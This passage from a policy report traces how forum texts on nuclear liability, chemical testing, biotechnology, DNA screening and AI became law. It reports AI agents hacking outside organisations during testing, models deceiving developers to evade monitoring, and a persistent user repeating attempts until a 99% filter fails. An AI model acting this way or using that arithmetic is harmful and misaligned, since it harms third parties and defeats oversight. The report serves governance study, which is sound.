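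### From a published policy to lower risk

A company can publish a sensible policy and still fail to follow it. In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers, filters meant to block help with biological weapons. For the next eleven months, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reported.

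The gap does not mean that any contractor sought help with a weapon. But someone who read about the safeguard would reasonably have assumed it was working, and nobody outside the company could have discovered otherwise. The public knows about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it. An auditor with access might have found it in a day by sending test messages through every route into the model and checking whether the filter responded. Neither the OECD's questionnaire nor an index based on published documents includes such a test.

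Following a policy perfectly may still not reduce the risk by much. Suppose a filter runs on all traffic and blocks 99% of dangerous requests. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. A good company would notice such a user and close the account, so monitoring might matter more than making the filter slightly more accurate. The user could also switch to a competitor's model that has no filter, in which case the first company's compliance would not have made the world safer.

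To find out whether a safeguard reduces risk, researchers need to attack it with realistic skill and persistence, or compare what people can do with and without the model. The results depend on the attackers as well as the safeguard, so they go out of date as people share new methods.

Some developers publish their own estimates of the remaining danger. Anthropic, for example, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings "very low" in February 2026 and later raised its rating to "low". The change usefully shows that the company has become more worried, but not whether it thinks the risk doubled or rose tenfold. Another company could also use the same words for a very different level of danger.

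In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot that gives outsiders more access. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models' alignment (roughly, whether they behave as people intend), its safeguards and its monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors work in a secure environment at the company and hold discussions with employees, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

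These assessors are much better placed than readers of an OECD report to see whether staff follow a policy, and they may be able to test whether it works. The rules on publication will matter because OpenAI has good reason to want time to fix a dangerous flaw before the public hears of it, but a long delay would leave customers and governments relying on a safeguard that the assessors already knew was broken.

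## Nuclear power, chemicals and biotechnology: when forum work took effect

Government inspectors have checked safety work in chemical-testing laboratories for decades, under rules that countries agreed at the OECD, while AI companies are only beginning to let outsiders check theirs. The OECD and its predecessor also produced rules on nuclear accidents and guidance on genetically modified organisms, and the World Economic Forum helped to start a scheme for checking orders of synthetic DNA. These four cases give some idea of why some of this work became law and some stayed voluntary.

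### Nuclear power: who pays for an accident

A serious reactor accident can contaminate several countries, and some of the illness it causes may not appear for many years. Under ordinary law, a victim might have to work out whether the operator, the builder or a supplier was to blame, then prove it in court. In the 1950s, companies worried that a single accident could ruin them.

Western European governments dealt with both problems in the Paris Convention of 1960. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy*, the drafters wanted adequate compensation for the public without placing "an intolerable burden of liability" on the growing industry.

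The operator of a nuclear plant must pay for the damage from an accident even if it did nothing wrong, a rule known as strict liability. Victims have to prove only that the accident caused their losses, and they can claim only from the operator. If a badly made pump caused the accident, the operator would still pay, and it could recover the money from the manufacturer only if their contract said so. The operator must also hold insurance or other financial security to cover claims. The courts of the country where the accident happened normally hear all the claims, and they must not favour local victims over foreign ones.

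The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020) gives a practical reason for protecting suppliers from liability. Insurers can offer only so much nuclear cover. If every supplier had to insure against the same accident, they would use up that capacity without adding anything to what victims receive. But the protection also gives suppliers less reason to be careful, which is why Faure and Fiore (2009), in *An Economic Analysis of the Nuclear Liability Subsidy*, call the rule debatable.

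Operators benefited most from the cap on their liability. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (1960), in the version that applied until 2022, set the standard maximum at 15 million Special Drawing Rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or roughly €18 million. Governments could set a higher limit, or a lower one down to 5 million Special Drawing Rights.

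In 2004 the member countries agreed to replace this maximum with a minimum of €700 million. The European Union wanted its members to ratify the change by the end of 2006, but the change did not take effect until 1 January 2022, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Protocol to Amend the Paris Convention on Nuclear Third Party Liability*. For almost eighteen years, the treaty still permitted amounts that governments had agreed were too low. Some countries raised their own limits in the meantime.

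The new rule still allows a cap, but it must be at least €700 million. The figures below are for ordinary nuclear power plants and come from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Nuclear Liability Amounts* (2024).

| Country | Operator's liability before the change | Operator's liability now | Security the operator must hold now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |
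| France | €700 million | €700 million | €700 million |
| Germany | Unlimited | Unlimited | €2.5 billion |
| Switzerland | Unlimited | Unlimited | €1.2 billion |
| Türkiye | 15 million Special Drawing Rights | €700 million, in lira | €700 million, in lira |
| United Kingdom | £140 million | €1.1 billion in 2026, and €1.2 billion from January 2027 | The same as the liability |

Most of the countries in the Paris Convention have also joined a second treaty that adds public money. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Brussels Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention on Third Party Liability* describes three layers of compensation. The operator pays at least the first €700 million. The country where the plant stands pays whatever is needed to bring the total to €1.2 billion. All member countries together contribute another €300 million, and those with more nuclear capacity pay more.

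Suppose an accident at a French plant did €10 billion of damage. The operator would pay €700 million, the French state €500 million and the member countries €300 million. Victims could count on €1.5 billion, or 15% of their losses, and politicians would decide whether they got any more. In Germany the operator would owe the whole €10 billion, but it has to keep financial security for only €2.5 billion. How much of the rest victims received would depend on the company's assets, which is the problem Shavell described.

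A bad nuclear accident can cost much more than ten billion euros. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 gives a sense of scale, although Japan does not belong to the Paris Convention. By April 2025 the plant's operator, TEPCO, had paid about 11.55 trillion yen in compensation, including the cost of decontamination, according to its *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). In July 2026 TEPCO (2026) expected its payments to pass 11.7 trillion yen by the end of August. At recent exchange rates that is well over €60 billion, or more than forty times what the two European treaties guarantee. By July 2026 TEPCO had applied for outside funding 171 times, and more than 98% of the money it had received came as grants from a state-backed fund.

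A liability cap works as a subsidy, because the operator does not have to insure against damage above it. Faure and Fiore report estimates of the subsidy's value in France, which assume that an accident would cost €10 billion to €100 billion and that the yearly chance of a reactor core melting is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The subsidy for all the country's reactors was between €8 million and €191 million a year under an old cap of €91 million, and between €1 million and €162 million under the €700 million cap. Nobody knows which assumptions are closer to the truth, so the effect of raising the cap is uncertain. The increase removed most of the subsidy if the lowest cost and probability are right, but only about 15% of it if the highest are.

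The United States caps nuclear operators' liability without leaving taxpayers to fund the layer of cover above private insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 originally provided $60 million of private cover and $500 million from the government. From 1975, Congress replaced the government's share with a levy on every reactor operator, payable after a serious accident at any plant. By 2005 the industry-funded total was about $10.8 billion, still far less than the Fukushima accident cost. The levy gives each operator a financial reason to care how its competitors run their reactors.

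The Paris Convention had an effect. Governments wrote it into national law, courts can apply it, and operators buy the insurance it requires. It is less clear that it made anyone safer, since limiting an operator's liability also weakens its reason to be careful, and safety regulators have to make up for that. No accident on the scale of Fukushima has happened in a country that is party to the convention, so the compensation system has not faced a real test.

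### Chemicals: one test for every market

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide has to show regulators how toxic it is. As more countries began to demand this evidence in the 1970s, companies risked having to repeat the same study for each of them. If a rat study cost €1 million and six countries each required their own, the company would spend €6 million and use six times as many rats to learn the same thing. A government could also use its testing rules to keep foreign products out.

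The OECD Council responded in May 1981 with a binding Decision on the mutual acceptance of data. According to the OECD's *Legal Acts / Standards*, the Decision obliges each member country to accept safety data from any other member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice.

A test guideline describes how to carry out one kind of study. It might specify which animals to use, how to give them the chemical, for how long, and what to measure afterwards. Good laboratory practice covers how the laboratory is run. The OECD's list includes laying out storage areas to prevent contamination, cleaning and calibrating equipment, handling animals, and recording and archiving results. An inspector can then check years later whether the numbers in a report match the original records.

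These checks were meant to guard against fraud. In the 1970s, American officials had discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large commercial testing firm, had falsified safety studies. Even if a study used a sound method, a foreign regulator could hardly be expected to trust it when the laboratory might have invented the results.

In 1989 the Council closed a gap left by the 1981 Decision. The Government of Canada explains that a second act required countries to monitor their laboratories through inspections and audits of individual studies, and limited the right to have data accepted abroad to countries that did so. A government that neglects its inspections pays no fine, but its laboratories would lose foreign customers and would presumably complain.

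Governments have to accept the data, but they can still draw their own conclusions from it. France and Japan could read the same rat study and reach opposite decisions on whether to allow a pesticide. This freedom probably made a binding rule much easier to accept.

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the organisation's chemicals work saves governments and companies more than €309 million a year. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* breaks this down into €317.9 million in savings minus €8.8 million in costs, based mainly on 2018 surveys of governments and industry. Companies also need about 32,700 fewer animals a year to test new industrial chemicals. A previous estimate of the savings, from data for 2006 to 2008, was €177 million a year.

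The OECD was again assessing its own programme, with data from companies that benefit from it. But the basic claim is hard to doubt, because one study costs less than six. Countries outside the organisation evidently agree, since the OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety* reports that seven non-members take part alongside the 38 members. Industry likes the system too, and Business at OECD's *Chemicals Committee* cites the savings as a reason the work matters.

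The €309 million measures avoided expense, though, and is a poor guide to how many people the system has protected. The 1981 Decision makes the tests that governments demand cheaper and more trustworthy, but does not itself require anyone to test a chemical. It may encourage governments to demand more tests, which would be a safety benefit, but nobody has quantified it.

### Biotechnology: voluntary guidance that spread

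Scientists learned in the 1970s to move genes from one organism to another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to discuss precautions for small-scale laboratory research. Within a few years companies wanted to grow modified microbes in industrial tanks and plant modified crops outdoors. A living organism can multiply and spread, so a mistake in a field might be impossible to undo.

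According to *Activities of the OECD group of national experts on safety in biotechnology* (Ilnicka-Olejniczak, 1993), about eighty experts from research, industry and government spent three years on a report about these larger uses. The OECD published it in 1986, and it became known as the Blue Book. That July, the OECD Council turned the report's main ideas into a non-binding Recommendation.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Safety Considerations for Applications of Recombinant DNA* (1986) treats industrial and outdoor uses differently. The Council expected most industrial uses to involve low-risk organisms, for which good ordinary factory practice would be enough. More dangerous organisms would need physical or biological containment matched to their risk. For crops and other outdoor uses, the Council wanted an independent review of each case before release and a gradual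 progression from one setting to the next.

A company developing a drought-resistant maize plant would start in the laboratory, then grow it in a closed chamber and a greenhouse. If nothing worrying happened, it would try a small field and finally a large one. At each stage the company would learn more about how the plant behaved while the plant was still fairly easy to destroy. A footnote loosened the "case by case" approach by letting governments exempt whole classes of proposals from official review.

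The trade motive was at least as strong for biotechnology as it had been for chemicals. The Council wanted to promote international commerce and reduce national barriers to trade in it, and warned against "undue burdens" on the technology. It also stated that there was "no scientific basis for specific legislation" on recombinant organisms.

The report became influential anyway. In *Basic framework for risk assessment for transgenic plants developed by the OECD*, Bergmans (2006) credits it with coining the terms "case-by-case" and "step-by-step". In *Perspective on OECD activities from a non-member country*, Atanassov (2006) wrote from Bulgaria that countries had based national biosafety rules on its principles. According to *OECD Blue Book has become a citation classic*, participants from every sector cited the report in negotiations, and international biosafety training courses used it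 as a reference text.

Bergmans and Atanassov wrote for a special issue based on an OECD workshop about the Blue Book, and such an issue was unlikely to include the book's harshest critics. But the two phrases do appear in later law, including the European Union's 2001 directive on releasing modified organisms.

The European Community did not follow the advice against legislating. It passed laws specifically on modified organisms in 1990, while the United States relied mostly on statutes it already had. From the late 1990s the European Union stopped approving new modified crops for several years, and the United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic assessed risk in much the same way but were not equally willing to accept it, so the shared method did not prevent trade barriers.

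The Recommendation remains in force. In 2021 some experts who had worked with the OECD proposed updating it for newer techniques such as genome editing, according to ISAAA's *Experts Initiate to Modernize OECD Biotechnology and Biosafety Recommendation of 1986* (2021).

### DNA synthesis: checking orders before they ship

Researchers can now order DNA made to their specifications and receive it by post. Nearly all of these orders are harmless, and screening is meant to catch the rare exceptions. The company compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and checks whether the customer is a real researcher with a legitimate reason to want it.

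The economics are the reverse of those in chemicals. A company that screens orders has to pay for software and for experts to review doubtful ones, and it may lose an impatient customer to a rival that does not screen. The benefit goes to the people who are protected from disease. This externality explains why careful companies might want a law that forces the others to screen too.

Voluntary screening by DNA suppliers began well before the World Economic Forum took an interest. On its page about a common screening mechanism, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, cites US government guidance from 2010 and an industry protocol from 2017. In January 2020, NTI and the Forum published *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction*, which proposed a shared screening system for DNA suppliers around the world.

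That proposal led to working software called the Common Mechanism, which a group of specialists in DNA synthesis, biosecurity and policy helped to design. Wheeler et al. (2024) describe it in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The obstacles they list to wider screening include cost, existing commercial practices and the difficulty of getting companies in many countries to follow the same approach. Another is the benchtop synthesiser, which lets a laboratory make its own DNA without placing an order that a supplier could screen.

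In February 2024 NTI's project became an independent Swiss foundation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). It gives the screening tool away, which removes part of the cost of screening, but someone at the company still has to examine the orders it flags and decide whether to fill them. Longterm Wiki's *IBBIS (International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science)* records that the foundation also started a consortium on screening standards in November 2025.

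Governments have moved more slowly. In 2024 the United States issued a framework under which scientists with federal research money were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. It did not cover privately funded buyers. The framework followed from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, so worry about AI helped to produce it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2024.

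The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would go further by legally requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA in the European Union to carry out screening. The European Parliament and the member governments have to approve such a proposal before it becomes law. Much of the text is meant to make European biotechnology more competitive, for example by speeding up the approval of clinical trials, and has nothing to do with biological weapons.

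The path from the 2020 report to IBBIS is unusually easy to trace for World Economic Forum work, because the report proposed a tool and some of the same people then built it. The report's influence on the law is harder to establish, because the law may also reflect the American guidance of 2010, which preceded the report, and fear of AI, which came later. Nobody can say whether screening has prevented an attack, since a company that refuses an order rarely finds out what the customer would have done with it.

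### What separates the binding rules from the rest

| | Nuclear liability | Chemical test data | Recombinant DNA | DNA synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | A reactor accident that harms several countries | Toxic products and unreliable tests | Modified organisms that spread | A deliberately made pathogen or toxin |
| Economic motive | Limit the industry's losses | Avoid paying twice for a test | Prevent trade barriers | Lower the cost of screening and stop careless rivals undercutting careful ones |
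| Instrument | Treaty, 1960 | OECD Decision, 1981 | OECD Recommendation, 1986 | Report, 2020, then a free tool |
| Enforcement | Courts and compulsory insurance | Inspections, and loss of acceptance abroad | None | Mostly none, apart from conditions on US research grants |
| Result | In national law, but untested by a huge accident | In daily use, with large savings | Method widely copied, laws still differ | Tool in existence, legal duties incomplete |

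One explanation is that governments accept binding rules on a dangerous technology when those rules also make trade cheaper or protect an industry. The nuclear and chemical cases fit this explanation well, since nuclear operators got a limit on their liability and chemical companies avoided duplicate tests.

The 1986 Recommendation shows that an economic motive is not enough to produce a binding agreement. Everyone involved wanted freer trade in biotechnology, yet the Council left the text voluntary. The likely reason, given in the Recommendation, is that methods for judging the risk of outdoor releases were less developed than those for factories, and general international guidelines would have been premature. Chemical regulators could promise to accept one another's results because they had already agreed on how to run the tests. In this respect AI looks more like biotechnology in 1986,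 because specialists still disagree about how to test the safety of an AI model, and a government could hardly promise to accept foreign test results until they agree.

An OECD Council act of December 1982 is a possible, though not very strong, example of a binding rule that arose without a trade motive. The Council decided that enough information for a "meaningful assessment of hazard" should exist before anyone sells a new chemical. This duty to learn about danger costs companies money. But the text of the act, published by the OECD, puts the list of data in a Recommendation and allows countries to apply it flexibly. A common list also spares exporters from preparing a different file for each country, so trade was probably part of the appeal.

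The OECD's 2023 Decision-Recommendation on chemical accidents comes closer. It covers preventing accidents at chemical plants and preparing for them. Nobody needs it to sell a product abroad, though even here a government might like that foreign competitors have to spend money on safety too.

The strongest evidence against the economic explanation comes from outside the OECD. The Cartagena Protocol, a UN treaty that governments adopted in 2000, lets countries assess living modified organisms and refuse to import them. It makes trade in seeds slower and more expensive, and the main exporters of modified crops fought hard to weaken it, but it still became binding law, with help from the Blue Book's methods. Many of the countries that pushed for the treaty were poor and mainly feared becoming a testing ground, though import controls can also protect local farmers. The economic explanation better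 predicts which countries would stay out, since the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia all export modified crops and have not joined.

The OECD is committed to growth, so its texts would mention trade whether or not trade was the reason governments agreed. This makes it harder to test whether trade was the reason. An economic motive in the preamble of a binding OECD Decision is weak evidence that it was, because the non-binding Recommendations include one too.

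The consequences of ignoring a rule may matter more than governments' reasons for writing it. A laboratory outside the inspection system loses foreign business, and a nuclear operator must show that it can pay before it can lawfully run a plant. Ignoring the Blue Book in 1986 or the screening proposal in 2020 carried no penalty. The American framework for synthetic DNA tried to create one by directing grant money to suppliers that screen. This method is promising because it needs no treaty, but it works only while a government keeps it in place and buyers depend on that government's money.

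Four cases are too few to show which conditions make forum work succeed, and these span more than sixty years and very different technologies. They were also chosen because they had visible results, and forgotten proposals may have had the same conditions. Three of the four come from the OECD or its predecessor, whose members were mostly rich countries with similar legal systems. In the early 1980s those countries made about four-fifths of the world's chemicals, so an agreement among them covered most of the market, which an AI agreement without China would not do.

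A better test is possible using the OECD's public compendium of legal instruments, which lists even those no longer in force. The OECD has produced around 450 since 1961. A researcher could pick out every one that deals with a dangerous technology, record its economic motive and penalties, and check what happened in national law over the following ten years.

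## How far texts on AI have become law

Since 2023 legislators have put several forum texts on AI into law, but the one that has spread furthest is a definition rather than a safety rule. To find out whether a forum influenced a law, researchers can compare the wording, check the dates, read the preamble and look for statements by the drafters. Similar wording alone proves little, because both sets of drafters may have used a third text, or the same officials may have worked on both.

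### The OECD definition of an AI system

The OECD approved a definition in November 2023 that describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition in the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*, shares 30 consecutive words with the OECD's. The wording in the Council of Europe's convention on AI is even closer to the OECD's.

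| Part of the definition | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Council of Europe convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | "explicit or implicit objectives" | The same | The same |
| Effect on surroundings | Outputs "can influence" them | Outputs "can influence" them | Outputs "may influence" them |
| Autonomy | Different systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | A system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | The same as the OECD |

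The convention's explanatory report states that the drafters took the definition from the OECD's revision of 8 November 2023. The evidence for the AI Act is less direct. The European Commission's *Recital 12*, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act, says the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations" but does not name the OECD. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reports that the OECD expected the EU to use its revision.

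The influence may have gone both ways. The European Parliament voted for a version of the Act containing "explicit or implicit objectives" in June 2023, five months before the OECD Council approved those words. Members of the Parliament may have seen an OECD draft, or the OECD may have adopted wording that it knew the EU wanted.

The phrase about autonomy is better evidence of borrowing. It comes from the OECD's 2019 definition. The OECD dropped it in 2023 because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changed over time, but the EU kept it. Two groups of drafters are less likely to independently choose the same slightly faulty phrase than the same sensible one.

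The match between the Act and the convention is harder to interpret. *Regulating AI from Europe* (Presno Linera and Meuwese, 2025) notes that negotiators finalised the two almost simultaneously. The European Commission also negotiated the convention on the EU's behalf, so some officials knew both texts well.

The definition brought no duty about catastrophic harm into law, and the OECD's AI Principles contained no such duty. The definition helps to decide which products a law covers, and it treats a program that sorts job applications the same as one that could help design a virus. The OECD added its sentence about overriding and shutting down harmful systems on 3 May 2024, seven weeks after the European Parliament had approved the Act. The Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk AI system, and the Commission had proposed this in 2021, so the OECD may have followed the EU on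 shutdown.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, opened for signature in September 2024. By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

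According to the Council of Europe, its AI convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from its member states, followed by a waiting period of more than three months. Only the EU has ratified so far, and it is not a member, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from member states. Even if all four had come in November, the treaty could not have entered into force before 2027.

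Signing the convention has some legal effect, because under the general law of treaties a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) describes an analysis by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but currently works mostly as a signal. Governments get credit for supporting it without having to change their laws. Ratification also takes time in parliaments and ministries. Some governments may be wary of the conference of member states that would start work once the treaty was in force, because it would monitor them and develop shared expectations about what the treaty requires.

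The exemptions matter a great deal for catastrophic risk. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments can exempt activities that protect national security. It mostly leaves out research on systems not yet made available for use. Governments must address the risks from private companies, but they can either apply the convention's obligations directly, as Norway has chosen to do, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) concludes that the exemptions for national security and most private activity will probably limit the convention's effectiveness.

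The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act. Its ratification, the only one so far, therefore adds few new duties for developers that already comply with the Act.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI partly covers catastrophe, since mass deaths would plainly violate the right to life. Governments that join must have measures to assess and reduce risks to human rights, and they must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. But they do not have to impose one, and the convention sets no test for dangerous abilities. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* describes the treaty's language as largely encouragement, with few precise legal rights.

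### The AI Act's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, whether or not a failure spreads from one system to another. Recital 110 of the Act cites "international approaches" that have identified several such dangers.

The wording of that list closely matches two forum texts. One of the dangers on it is "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the same 14 words appear in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The rest of the list closely follows the G7's Hiroshima code, including chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. With matches this long and an acknowledgement of international sources, coincidence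 is very unlikely.

The drafting record helps to date the borrowing. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note of 28 November to member governments, proposed that developers help write codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". The note's definition of systemic risk mentioned national security and public health but not biological weapons, self-copying or loss of control. Those dangers were probably added after the note, and so after the Bletchley summit in early November.

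However, forum texts probably had little to do with the decision to regulate these models. The member governments and the Parliament had each written rules for general-purpose AI into their own versions of the Act before the Bletchley summit. The summit and the G7 gave them a description of the danger while they were already negotiating the law.

The November note also presumed that a model was highly capable if its training took more than 10^26 calculations, the same figure President Biden had used four weeks earlier in an American order on AI. The EU may have copied the number, but the note does not give a source. The final Act lowers the threshold to 10^25, so it also covers models trained with a tenth as much computing.

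Under the Act, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the dangers. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are binding, unlike the list of dangers in the Act's introductory text. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The code asks them to write safety frameworks like those that developers promised in Seoul, so company practice has become part of how the law works. Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the Act lets private actors decide too much about what systemic risk means.

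The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the harms the rules cover.

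The AI Office used its powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests after their AI agents had hacked into outside organisations. Both companies had already voluntarily provided documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

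Those cases exposed a possible gap in the law. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market and that the agents were still in testing. The November 2023 draft had explicitly excluded research and development before release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

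If a court agrees with the official, the Act would apply to an escaped model only after the escape. If the lawyers are right, a developer could keep a dangerous model in its laboratory indefinitely without the duties that apply on release. Either result would seriously limit the Act, because loss of control could begin before anyone sells the model.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 deals with catastrophe more directly than the AI Act. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

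The law has applied since January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it, but they choose their own risk thresholds. They must also send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. This requirement partly covers the period before release, which is in dispute in Europe.

According to the law's findings, California's legislature passed SB 53 mainly because large developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily but their reporting was inconsistent. This is good evidence that the law draws on company practice. The Seoul commitments may have contributed indirectly by persuading more companies to write frameworks, although Anthropic had published one eight months before that summit. SB 53 also uses a close variant of the OECD's definition of AI. Its threshold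 of 10^26 calculations matches the one in Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump had already revoked when California passed the law.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, provided this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Loss of control without such deception counts only if it causes death or injury. The law might therefore not require a report if an agent escaped without deceiving its developer and broke into another company's computers.

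New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report. Governor Kathy Hochul, who negotiated changes before signing it in December 2025, described it as building on California's framework, so that law is its nearest source. New York has already opened registration for developers.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires yearly independent audits from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, this is the first such requirement in any American state. No summit declaration or OECD text requires such audits. The closest precedent is a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. An auditor with enough access might catch a lapse like the one in Anthropic's filters for contractors.

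| Law | When it applies | Main duties on very large harms | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | EU negotiations, with dangers listed from Bletchley and the G7 |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, report critical incidents | Company practice |
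| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster reporting | California's law |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits | Earlier American laws and bills |

The US federal government has relied on voluntary measures. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that in October 2026 three US agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during training or testing in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instructions. The practices cover the gap in the EU's rules fairly well, but no company has to follow them.

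### What governments have promised each other

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is the oldest and most explicit international statement about catastrophe from AI. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, accepted that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as Fortune (2023) reported. The declaration committed them to co-operate on research and meet again, but it did not require any government to restrict a model. Its main practical results were the later summits, the International AI Safety Report and the wording in the AI Act.

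In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU went a little further and agreed to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. The companies' safety commitments came from the same meeting. But the closing statement in Paris in February 2025 contained no such thresholds and concentrated on access, sustainability and work. It was not legally binding, and the United States and Britain did not sign it. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 gave more attention to sharing AI's benefits, and its declaration was also voluntary.

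Reporting under the Hiroshima code remained voluntary during France's G7 presidency in 2026, so the G7 still could not make a developer test a model or delay its release.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a much wider membership. The General Assembly created it and the scientific panel in the same resolution in August 2025, and governments held the first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The chairs summarise the discussion, and no country has to act on it. The White House had rejected centralised international control of AI in September 2025.

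Talks between the United States and China may matter more, because companies in those two countries build most of the leading models. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to start a dialogue on AI and open a channel for discussing incidents. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

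The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement after the talks included that agreement. The agreement places no duty on developers, and "involved" could mean approving each strike or only switching the system on. The incident channel is more practical, since it could help one government explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack.

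Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government set out four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
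- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes leaders will agree the compact at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft technical standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The standards may prove more useful than the compact, because leaders could endorse all four of its aims without deciding which developers must report an incident, to whom or how soon. The compact is still a proposal, and G20 leaders' agreements are not legally binding.

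### Why no binding global rule exists

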